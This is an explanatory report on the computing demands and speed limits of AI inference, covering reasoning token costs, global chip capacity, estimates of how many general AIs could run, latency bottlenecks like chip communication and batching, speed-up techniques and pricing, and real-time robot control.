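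Most leading models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user often sees little of it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a news article on Alibaba's largest model, gives a limit of 262,000 reasoning tokens and a speed of 77.6 tokens a second. At that speed, using the whole allowance would take 56 minutes. The model has 95 billion active weights, so this much reasoning would take 5×10^16 FLOP excluding attention, almost 900 times as much as a 300-token answer without reasoning.

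Reasoning increases the total arithmetic much more than the arithmetic per second, because the model generates tokens one after another. The main effect for the user is a longer wait. Reasoning can also substitute for model size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of two models, with 13 billion active weights, solves reasoning problems about as well as the larger one, with 49 billion, if it uses more reasoning tokens. It still does worse on tests of knowledge, because reasoning cannot supply facts the model never learned.

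Running attempts in parallel increases the arithmetic per second. If a system tries a problem ten times at once and keeps the best answer, it does ten times the work, plus the work of choosing, in about the same time. The attempts can share one copy of the weights.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each agent in a team needs its own context. Ten copies of Kimi K2.6, each writing 100 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context, need about 1.1×10^15 FLOP/s, which is roughly Carlsmith's figure. A hundred copies would need 450 GB of memory for their contexts, nearly as much as the model's weights take up.

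Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens and the accompanying input. One model would have to write 58 tokens a second for 24 hours to produce that much output.

Continuous video may need the most computing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash divides a picture into a grid of small patches and merges each three-by-three block of patches into one token. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, a common choice, a picture of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. At ten pictures a second, a model with Kimi's 32 billion active weights would need 6.6×10^14 FLOP/s to process them, not counting attention. The pictures would also fill a million-token context in under two minutes, so a machine that takes in video all day has to shrink or discard most of it. Sound needs far less computing.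 At 25 tokens a second, for example, it would take 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s.

### Learning while running

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, and learning from that token takes 6. The first 2 produce the output, as usual. The computer then works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, and each layer needs two more calculations of the same size:

1. How should each weight change to reduce the error? This is the learning itself.
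2. How much did each of the layer's inputs contribute to the error? The layer before it needs this answer to do its own learning.

*How To Scale Your Model* derives this for a single layer, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives the same derivation. For Kimi K2.6, learning brings the total to 192 billion FLOP per token, not counting attention.

Training a model takes more than three times as much memory as running it. While training Kimi K2, Moonshot AI stored each weight in two bytes and the pending change to it in four. Together these took up about 6 terabytes, 12 times as much as Kimi K2.6's weights take up in use. The computer must also store every layer's intermediate results until it has worked backwards through them, or else recalculate them.

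A model that learns while in use is also harder to share. Thousands of users can share one copy of the weights only if everyone uses the same weights. If the model learned separately for each user, each would need a separate 500 GB copy.

One way around this is to freeze the main weights and train a small add-on. Raschka lists a coding model made of a standard 27-billion-weight model and a 934-megabyte add-on. An add-on that size is small enough to store one for every user. Training it also takes less arithmetic, roughly 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6, because there is no need to calculate how each frozen weight should change. It is an open question whether such a small add-on could hold everything a person learns in years at a job.

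### What the world's chips could serve

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 accelerators could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI assumed racks of 72 chips, four-bit weights, and a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for every user.

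For each stage, Epoch AI calculated how long the arithmetic and the data movement take, and assumed that the slower of the two determines the stage's speed. As on the DGX Spark, arithmetic limits reading and memory bandwidth limits writing. A rack can do both at the same time by reading one user's request while it writes another's answer.

Epoch AI then adjusted the estimate to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

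| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | World output, tokens per second | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column is the output divided by 35. Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last because the chips must read 16 times as much for every token they write, and attention increases the computing needed for each of those tokens.

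The last row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent that takes a hundred steps in one task can keep most of its context in memory from step to step. A model with DeepSeek's more efficient attention would also lose much less speed at that context length.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, based on indirect evidence such as the number of tokens Google processes. If both trends continue, the resulting shortage will affect long agent tasks first.

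### How many general AIs could run at once

In *Counting AGIs* (2024), cash and Taylor try to predict how many general AIs could run when the first one arrives. They divide the available computing by the amount one general AI needs. To estimate the available computing, they assume that the developer runs the AI on the machines that trained it. If a training run in 2030 takes about 2×10^29 FLOP and lasts 100 days, those machines perform about 2.2×10^22 FLOP/s.

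The second number is much harder to estimate, and the paper uses several methods. Three of them count an AGI as one human worker if it produces 13.33 tokens, or about ten words, per second. This rate is a deliberately generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks.

| Assumption about the cost of one AGI | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training computing has since GPT-3 | 7,800 |
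| The model is 100 times as large as GPT-4, and chips are as efficient as the H100 | 20 million |
| One AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's estimate | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays the same as GPT-4's | 6.1 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 800,000, even though they are for the same year and almost the same training run. If an AGI only has to match human typing speed, 1.16 tokens a second, every token-based estimate rises more than elevenfold. If it needs a thousand tokens where a person would need one, they fall by a factor of a thousand. Cash and Taylor conclude that the number is probably between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, which is too wide a range to plan around.

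Based on Epoch AI's figures, the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak of 4.2×10^22 FLOP/s at four-bit precision. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough for 42 million brains, which falls between the 14 million and 570 million users that the same chips could serve with Kimi K2.6. The agreement is mostly luck, because the brain count depends on a guess about neurons and the user count depends on how much people ask a model to read.

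### Whether existing hardware is enough

By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they run on chips already in data centres. They have improved quickly. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 14%, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39%, and Kimi K3 scored 42%, according to results Moonshot AI published in July 2026.

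The hardware for much general cognitive work may already exist. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has only 16 billion active weights when it writes, so it needs about 3×10^12 FLOP/s to produce 100 tokens a second. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results level with leading closed models on several tests of coding and office work. If so little computation is enough for that, better training may add many of the missing abilities with little extra computation when the model runs.

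Another possibility is that models do well on the kinds of work that happen to need little computing. DeepSeek's model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. On SpreadsheetBench 2, a test of spreadsheet work, none of the six models in Moonshot AI's comparison scored above 35%. A general AI would also have to watch the world continuously and learn from its experience, and today's models do little of either. Some of these abilities may need much larger models, but nobody can say how much larger until a model has them.

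With the known extras, watching ten pictures a second and learning from all of them, a model of Kimi K2.6's size would need about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, not counting attention. One GB300 has a peak of 1.5×10^16 FLOP/s, though at a lower precision than training normally uses. The 6 terabytes of weights and pending changes would fit in the memory of 21 of these chips, less than a third of a rack. Even a model 100 times the size of Kimi K2.6 would fit in three racks when it was not learning. If the missing abilities need much more computing, existing hardware could probably still hold one general AI, but the world could run far fewer copies of it than the tables above suggest.

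## Why models answer slowly, and how they are made faster

With 8,000 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6 needs about 1.3×10^13 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, which is roughly a thousandth of the peak of one GB300. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, wrote only about 100 tokens a second. Most of a user's wait comes from fetching weights from memory and passing messages between chips, and adding arithmetic units would not make either faster.

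### From the prompt to the last token

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token question to Llama 3.1 70B, which runs on a single H100 and is stored at one byte per weight. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that an H100 in practice reaches 70% of its peak arithmetic rate and 75% of its peak memory bandwidth. That gives 1.4×10^15 FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 2.5 terabytes (TB) per second.

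As on the DGX Spark, arithmetic limits how fast the model reads the question, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. Reading the question takes 1.4×10^14 FLOP, which the chip does in 0.1 seconds, while fetching the weights takes 0.028 seconds. For each token after the first, the chip spends another 0.028 seconds fetching the weights and only 0.0001 seconds on arithmetic. It therefore writes about 35 tokens a second, and a 300-token answer takes 8.5 seconds.

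The model spends about 1% of the wait reading the question. This share grows with the length of the prompt, and a 50,000-token document would take at least five seconds to read.

When a model runs on several chips, they also have to exchange results, which adds a delay. The least time in which they can write a token is therefore:

time per token = bytes read ÷ (number of chips × bandwidth of each chip) + communication delay

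The bytes read are the weights the model uses plus the stored keys and values for every user it is serving. If the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, the arithmetic time replaces the first term.

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's study, applies the first term to a chip whose memory is full. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.3 TB per second, so reading all of it once takes 24 milliseconds (ms). If the chip must do this for every token, it can write about 42 tokens a second.

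The same calculation gives a lower speed for a newer chip, the GB300. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Reading all of that memory once takes 36 ms, which allows 28 tokens a second. Each GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but only 2.4 times the bandwidth, so reading its full memory takes longer. For a model of fixed size, however, the GB300 is faster. It can read Llama's 70 GB in just under 9 ms, compared with 21 ms for the H100 at its theoretical peak.

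A model can generate text faster than this only if each chip reads just part of its memory for each token. Providers usually achieve this by spreading the model over more chips.

### Why adding chips stops helping

If two chips each hold half of every layer's weights, each has half as much to fetch. But each then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips must add their parts together and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next step can start. A standard language model split over many chips needs about four all-reduces per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs about 320 for every token, and they must run one after another.

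In Erdil's simplest formula, a message takes one microsecond to pass between neighbouring chips, and each all-reduce involves about the square root of the total number of chips. The table applies this formula to Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, serving a single user on H100s at peak bandwidth.

| Number of H100s | Reading weights | Passing messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
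| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

Going from 8 chips to 26 raises the model's speed by only half, and adding more than 26 makes it slower. The same formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens a second on 11 chips for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and 56 tokens a second on 173 chips for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is based on an outside report of its design.

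Real chips are slower than this because starting an all-reduce takes time, no matter how little data it carries. Erdil puts this fixed delay at 6.8 microseconds with the fastest method in NVIDIA's communication software, and Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds for another method. With 320 all-reduces per token, these delays total 2 to 10 ms. The slower method's delay alone would limit the model to about 100 tokens a second.

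For a large model on the best number of chips, the formula implies that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore makes the model only about 26% faster, while halving the message delay makes it about 59% faster. The square-root rule fits older measurements well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took 4, 13 and 32 ms per token at their fastest. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the other two.

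Model designers can also reduce the number of messages. In PaLM, each layer runs its attention and feedforward steps in parallel, which can cut the all-reduces from four to two. Mixtures of experts also need fewer messages, because a chip that holds whole experts exchanges data only about the tokens the router sends it.

On current racks, fixed delays slow models more than fetching weights does. A GB300 rack would in theory need only 0.03 ms to fetch the 16 GB of weights that Kimi K2.6 uses for one token. But Epoch AI inferred a fixed delay of 5 ms per token from measured runs, and that delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens a second.

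### Why sharing is cheap and slow

Engineers call a group of requests that share each fetch of the weights a batch. Adding a request to the batch costs almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, which happens at a batch size of:

bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 with one byte per weight, that is about 300. If nothing else mattered, 300 people could share the chip and each get answers as quickly as one person using it alone, at a three-hundredth of the cost.

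As the batch grows, the chip must also fetch more keys and values, because each user has their own. The messages between chips get longer, and in a mixture of experts, the batch uses more of the experts because different users need different ones. Erdil's formula for this last effect assumes that the router picks experts at random. In Kimi K2.6, one token uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, or 2%. By the formula, the tokens of 48 users would together use 64% of them, and those of 200 users nearly all. Such a model can therefore answer much faster when it serves one user than when it serves many at once.

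Small batches raise the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*, which interpolates between benchmark runs, puts the cost on H100s at $0.18 per million tokens with about 20 simultaneous requests and $0.37 with about 8.

Serving a model more slowly makes it cheaper only up to a point. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) estimates that a rack is most economical with a batch of about 2,000 requests and 64 passes a second, or 128,000 tokens a second in total. At a slower pace, the rack would have time to read the same weights twice for each token, but the second reading would be useless.

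Providers can offer discounts to customers who accept slower answers, because requests that can wait help to fill quiet periods. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% off for up to eight hours, according to its price list, *Flagship models*.

### The price of speed

Erdil combined these limits into a curve for each model that shows the lowest cost at every speed. The simplest version of the theory, which ignores message length, predicts that a token at the highest speed costs only about three times as much as at the cheapest speed. In the full version, cost rises far more steeply with speed because long messages slow the chips down. A provider who wants speed then has to shrink the batch, so fewer users share the cost.

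The table compares two points on the curve for H100s at $2 an hour. The good-value point suits a customer who will pay much more for faster tokens. The fastest point is the highest speed regardless of cost, and its price follows from Erdil's chip counts if the chips serve a single user. All the figures are for a setup in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

| Model | Good value | Cost per million tokens | Fastest possible | Cost per million tokens |
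|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 tokens/s | $0.27 | 189 tokens/s | about $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 tokens/s | $1.31 | 122 tokens/s | about $219 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 tokens/s | $1.10 | 215 tokens/s | about $36 |

The fastest setups cost 33 to 260 times as much and at most double the speed. Most of the extra cost comes from the last few tokens per second, because letting a handful of users share the chips would cut the cost severalfold and slow each user only a little.

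These results come from a model of the hardware, which Erdil checked against the market. The speeds and prices companies offered in 2024 fit the model's curves if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it arrived twice as fast. But one leading provider ran Llama 3 70B faster for its price than the curve allowed, even with one-byte weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must have been producing more than one token per pass.

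### Drafting with a smaller model

The best-known of these methods is speculative decoding. A small, fast model generates a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, the same way it processes a prompt. The large model therefore fetches its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each token.

The checking works as follows:

1. The small model drafts, for example, five tokens and records the probability *q* it gave to each.
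2. The large model computes the probability *p* it would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. The software accepts each token with probability *p*/*q*, or with certainty if *p* is at least as large as *q*.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, favouring tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one.

The rule in steps 3 and 4 gives the text exactly the same statistical distribution as text written by the large model alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

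If each token has the same chance *a* of acceptance, a draft of *n* tokens yields on average (1 − *a*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens per round. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a five-token draft yields 3.4 tokens on average. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, the round takes 1.5 times as long as a single large-model pass, so the text appears 2.2 times as fast. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because at 80% no draft can yield more than five tokens on average.

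In Erdil's calculations for 16-bit weights, speculative decoding raises the good-value speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a 12% higher cost per token. Llama 3 70B gains less, from 69 to 95 tokens a second at about the same cost, because its draft model is closer to it in size. The method relies on idle arithmetic units to check the drafts. A provider with very large batches has few idle units, so every rejected token wastes arithmetic that could have served another user.

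### Storing weights in fewer bits

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the data a chip has to fetch, which nearly doubles the writing speed on a single chip. On many chips the gain is smaller, about 26% by Erdil's cube-root rule, because the message delays remain. In the full calculation for Llama 3 70B with speculative decoding, going from two bytes to one raises the good-value speed from 95 to 107 tokens a second and nearly halves the cost, from $0.51 to $0.27.

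Rounding the weights also makes a model less accurate, though only slightly at first. Kimi K2.6 already uses four bits for most of its weights, so halving them again would leave two bits, which can represent only four values. The speeds that providers advertise therefore already include most of the gain from rounding.

### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models predict many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. According to an explanation quoted in Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every blank in a single pass. The software keeps some of the predictions, perhaps a tenth, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again with those tokens in place. After ten passes the text is finished, however many tokens it contains.

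In July 2026, *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, listed the diffusion model Mercury 2 as the fastest, at 939 tokens a second. The second-fastest model reached 436. Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. Its open-weight successor, DiffusionGemma, returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds in June 2026, including network time.

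The passes do more arithmetic than ordinary decoding, because each one works on the whole text. With ten passes, the model processes every position ten times instead of once. This hardly matters when one user has a chip to themselves, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but it slows down large batches, which already keep those units busy. Filling several blanks in the same pass is faster but can make the text less coherent, because the model chooses each word without knowing the others.

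The diffusion models released so far are fairly small. Google compared Gemini Diffusion to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and DiffusionGemma has 26 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are active. It is an open question whether diffusion works as well for the strongest models.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Besides its high-bandwidth memory, every accelerator has some memory on the chip itself, which is much faster but takes up a lot of space. An H100 has an on-chip cache of about 50 megabytes, enough for less than a thousandth of Llama's weights.

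The company Cerebras avoids this by making a chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Willison notes that its WSE-3 chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 cores. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that each wafer has 44 GB of on-chip memory, and that a large model runs on a series of wafers, each holding different layers. The weights stay in place while each token's data moves from wafer to wafer. A model on a dozen wafers needs only eleven of these transfers per token, compared with hundreds of all-reduces on ordinary chips.

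In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that the model was roughly 15 times as fast as its predecessor. Some of the gain came from the model itself, which OpenAI described as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Later that month OpenAI raised the speed to over 1,200 tokens a second.

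Six months later, Cerebras hardware ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. OpenAI offered this mode only to selected customers at first and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

Groq, another chip company, also keeps weights in on-chip memory, but spreads them across many small chips. In July 2024 its service ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 330 tokens a second and an 8-billion-weight one at 1,050, according to Willison.

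Capacity is the main drawback of both designs. At 44 GB per wafer, the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fill 12 wafers and those of Kimi K3 would fill 36, before counting any user's context. Each token occupies only one wafer at a time, so a provider needs at least 36 requests in progress to keep 36 wafers busy. *The Economics of LLM Inference* estimates that such chips are often 5 to 10 times as fast as an H100 with the same model, but says that they cost more to make and do not benefit from NVIDIA's economies of scale.

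Ordinary accelerators have since closed some of the gap. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra runs up to eight times as fast as its standard service. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on these chips. Harris works for NVIDIA and gives no figure in tokens per second, but customers can buy the service, so special hardware is evidently not the only way to get large gains.

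Speed still depends heavily on the system. Akash Network, which sells computing power, cites tests from August 2026 in which the same 31-billion-weight model ran at 870 tokens a second on one system and 3,431 on another.

### Building the weights into the circuit

The Canadian company Taalas makes a chip for one model, with the weights fixed in the hardware. Its first product runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second, or one token every 0.06 ms. Cerebras ran the same model at 1,800 tokens a second when it opened its service in August 2024.

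Nobody can update such a chip. Taalas announced its chip in February 2026, when Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old and much better models of the same size were available. The chip also stores its weights in a mixture of three and six bits, which the company calls aggressive, according to Willison. Taalas plans to use four bits in the next generation.

A general AI that learned on the job could not store what it learned in fixed weights, though it might keep a small, changeable add-on in ordinary memory. Fixed weights look more promising for parts of a system that rarely change, such as speech recognition or the small model that drafts tokens for a large one.

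### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Epoch AI notes that ten tokens a second was good enough a few years ago, since that is faster than people read. Models that reason at length before they answer have made higher speeds valuable, and the leading companies now charge extra for faster output.

| Service | Speed | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times standard, or about 170 tokens/s | 6 times |
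| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (October 2026) | up to 8 times standard | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard (November 2026) | 103 tokens/s | standard |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode (November 2026) | up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times |

Edwards gives the standard speed of Opus 4.6 as 68.2 tokens a second. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the newer model's fast-mode price as $80 per million output tokens, against $40 for standard. In nine months, the price of fast mode thus fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price, for the same relative gain in speed. The drop may reflect cheaper hardware and better software, or only a change in Anthropic's pricing.

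OpenAI also charges double the standard price for the fast mode of GPT-6.2 Astra. Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027, and six times ($240 per million output tokens) after that.

Advertised speeds are usually maximums, but a guaranteed minimum is more useful for a program that has to meet a deadline. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees at least 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol 99% of the time, about a ninth of the model's top speed on Cerebras hardware.

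In Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model wrote 103 tokens a second at standard speed and its highest reasoning setting. The previous version, Fable 5.1, wrote 62.2 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.1*. But the first token of Fable 5.2's answer appeared only after 232 seconds, enough time to generate about 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Fast mode would reduce the wait to about a minute and a half at best. The much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was the quickest model to begin answering in Artificial Analysis's July comparison, took 0.35 seconds, still longer than the usual gap between speakers in conversation.

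Faster writing also doesn't shorten other delays, such as running tools and waiting for files. When Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of office tasks, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time would have gone to these other delays, and even a model that wrote instantly would finish those tasks less than nine times as fast.

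## Keeping up with speech and the physical world

A user with a hard question can wait nearly four minutes for Claude Fable 5.2 to start answering, but a robot that has just nudged a full glass has a fraction of a second to act. Acting late can be worse than not acting, because the robot may knock the glass over if it grabs at where the glass was.

Doing nothing is safe for some robots but not for others. The robot arms in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) hold their position when no new command arrives, so a pause mostly just delays them. A robot that is throwing, catching or balancing cannot pause in the middle.

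The slowest responses therefore matter more than the average. A controller that issues 50 commands a second issues 180,000 an hour, so if 99.9% of them are on time, 180 are still late. Black and colleagues' software plans for the longest of its last ten delays. Response times are less predictable for some models than for others. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open robot models on small computers. In the four setups where the number of tokens depends on the scene, the response time varied by 12 to 122% across 24 pictures from one task.

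### A delay budget for one movement

All of these robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Black and colleagues used π0.5, which has about 4 billion weights, to control a wheeled robot and measured how long each part of the process took. The model ran on an RTX 4090 graphics card in a separate computer connected to the robot by cable.

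| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera picture | 0 to 42 ms |
| Shrinking the pictures | 11 ms |
| Network | 21 ms |
| Model | 97 ms |
| Other software | 10 ms |
| Waiting for the next motor command | 0 to 20 ms |
| **Total** | **139 to about 200 ms** |

Black and colleagues measured the values in the four middle rows. The first row assumes a camera that takes at least 24 pictures a second, and the last follows from the robot's 50 commands a second. The table leaves out the time the motors then need to move the arm.

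The robot is thus about as quick as a person pressing a button (213 ms), but slower than the reflex that corrects a pushed arm (20 to 100 ms). Its reaction time can also be reduced without a faster model. On a stationary robot with a better computer for processing images, the network, image and software delays fell from 42 to 11 ms, while the model took as long as before.

### On board or in a data centre

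A robot can carry its own computer or send its pictures to a bigger one. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the delays for π0, an earlier model with 2.7 billion weights. They treat ten updates a second as acceptable, which allows 100 ms for each. The table shows how much of that 100 ms is left after subtracting their network delays.

| Where the model runs | Network delay | Left for the model |
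|---|---|---|
| On the robot | none | 100 ms |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 5 ms | 95 ms |
| Data centre, good wired connection | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| Nearby server, 5G | 25 ms | 75 ms |
| Nearby server, 4G | 70 ms | 30 ms |
| Data centre, 4G and a slow connection | 270 ms | nothing |

The server is usually the better choice because it is much faster than any computer a robot can carry. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, can run a model with about 4 billion weights in 100 ms. A B100 data-centre accelerator could run one with more than 70 billion in 95 ms.

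These are theoretical best cases. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090, the program reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) also found that servers were faster than onboard computers, by up to about three times, even with the Wi-Fi delay included. It cites earlier work in which onboard computing shortened a robot's battery life by up to 45%.

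Distance sets a minimum delay that no chip can reduce. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 ms to every round trip. Jiang and colleagues' slow connection takes 100 ms each way, long enough for light to cover 20,000 kilometres of fibre, or half the Earth's circumference. Detours and network equipment usually cause most of a delay that long. A wireless connection can also fail, so a robot needs an onboard system that can at least stop it safely.

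### A slow model that plans and a fast one that moves

Many robots divide the work between a large, slow model that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast one that controls the body. Robotics researchers call these System 2 and System 1.

Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid robot of this kind. Its slow model has 7 billion weights and updates 7 to 9 times a second. Its fast model has 80 million weights and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

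The slow model condenses its results into a single list of numbers, which it keeps overwriting in shared memory. The fast model combines the latest list with new camera images and makes 22 to 29 movements before the list changes. Each model has its own low-power GPU.

Dividing the work between a slow model and a fast one reduces the memory bandwidth needed. At one byte per weight, fetching the slow model's 7 billion weights eight times a second takes 56 GB per second, and fetching the fast model's weights 200 times a second takes 16 GB per second. Running the slow model 200 times a second would take 1,400 GB per second, about five times what Jetson Thor can deliver.

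Figure trained the two models together on about 500 hours of robot movements controlled remotely by people. During training, it offset the two models' inputs by the same delay as in real use, so the fast model learned to work with slightly outdated plans. Figure reports that the robot picked up thousands of household objects it had never seen, but does not give a success rate.

Other developers use the same division, including NVIDIA in *GR00T N1* (2025). Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third level, System 0, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In this design, the fast model controls the whole body, including the legs.

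Figure released its newest model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model tidied rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes it had not trained in. Pre-training on a large new dataset raised its success rate in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, so a robot with fast control can still be slow at chores.

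Running a model's parts at two speeds helps more when the fast part is small. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if π0's language model ran only five times a second on Jetson Thor, the rest of π0 could update 28 times a second instead of 19. That is still far below 200, because the rest of π0 has about 700 million weights and uses some of them ten times per update.

### Moving while the next plan is computed

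Robots also gain time by planning several movements at once, a technique called action chunking. π0.5 plans 50 movements, enough for one second, and the robot carries out about half of them before switching to a new plan.

The simplest approach is to stop the robot while the model computes the next plan. The robot could instead keep moving and switch when the new plan arrives, but the two plans may conflict. For example, if the old plan goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching halfway makes the arm jerk. Averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

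Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, works like software that fills in a missing part of a photograph:

1. The model starts on the next plan while the robot is still carrying out the current one.
2. The software predicts how many movements the robot will make in the meantime. If planning takes 120 ms and each movement lasts 20 ms, it will make six.
3. The software copies those six movements into the new plan and fixes them, since they will already have happened.
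4. The model fills in the rest. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds, so that they suit both the new camera pictures and the fixed movements. The old plan's later movements also have some influence, which fades the further ahead they are.
5. The robot switches to the new plan as soon as it is ready.

Black and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran 480 trials over 28 hours of robot time, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay to some. Real-time chunking worked as well with the extra delay as without it. Robots that stopped to plan got steadily slower as the delay grew, and two averaging methods made the arms shake so badly that they triggered the safety stop. Even when the pauses were not counted, robots using real-time chunking finished sooner than those that stopped to plan, because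 they made fewer mistakes.

The method increases the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed this extra time by training the model on plans whose first few movements were already fixed. The total delay averaged 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original method on the same server, and the robot made espresso and built boxes about equally well with both methods. But developers have to guess the range of delays in advance. This model could handle delays of up to 200 ms.

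Current robots use the technique. In *Pixel* (2026), the model usually runs on a gaming-class GPU in a laptop on the robot. It plans in the background while a separate controller keeps the body moving.

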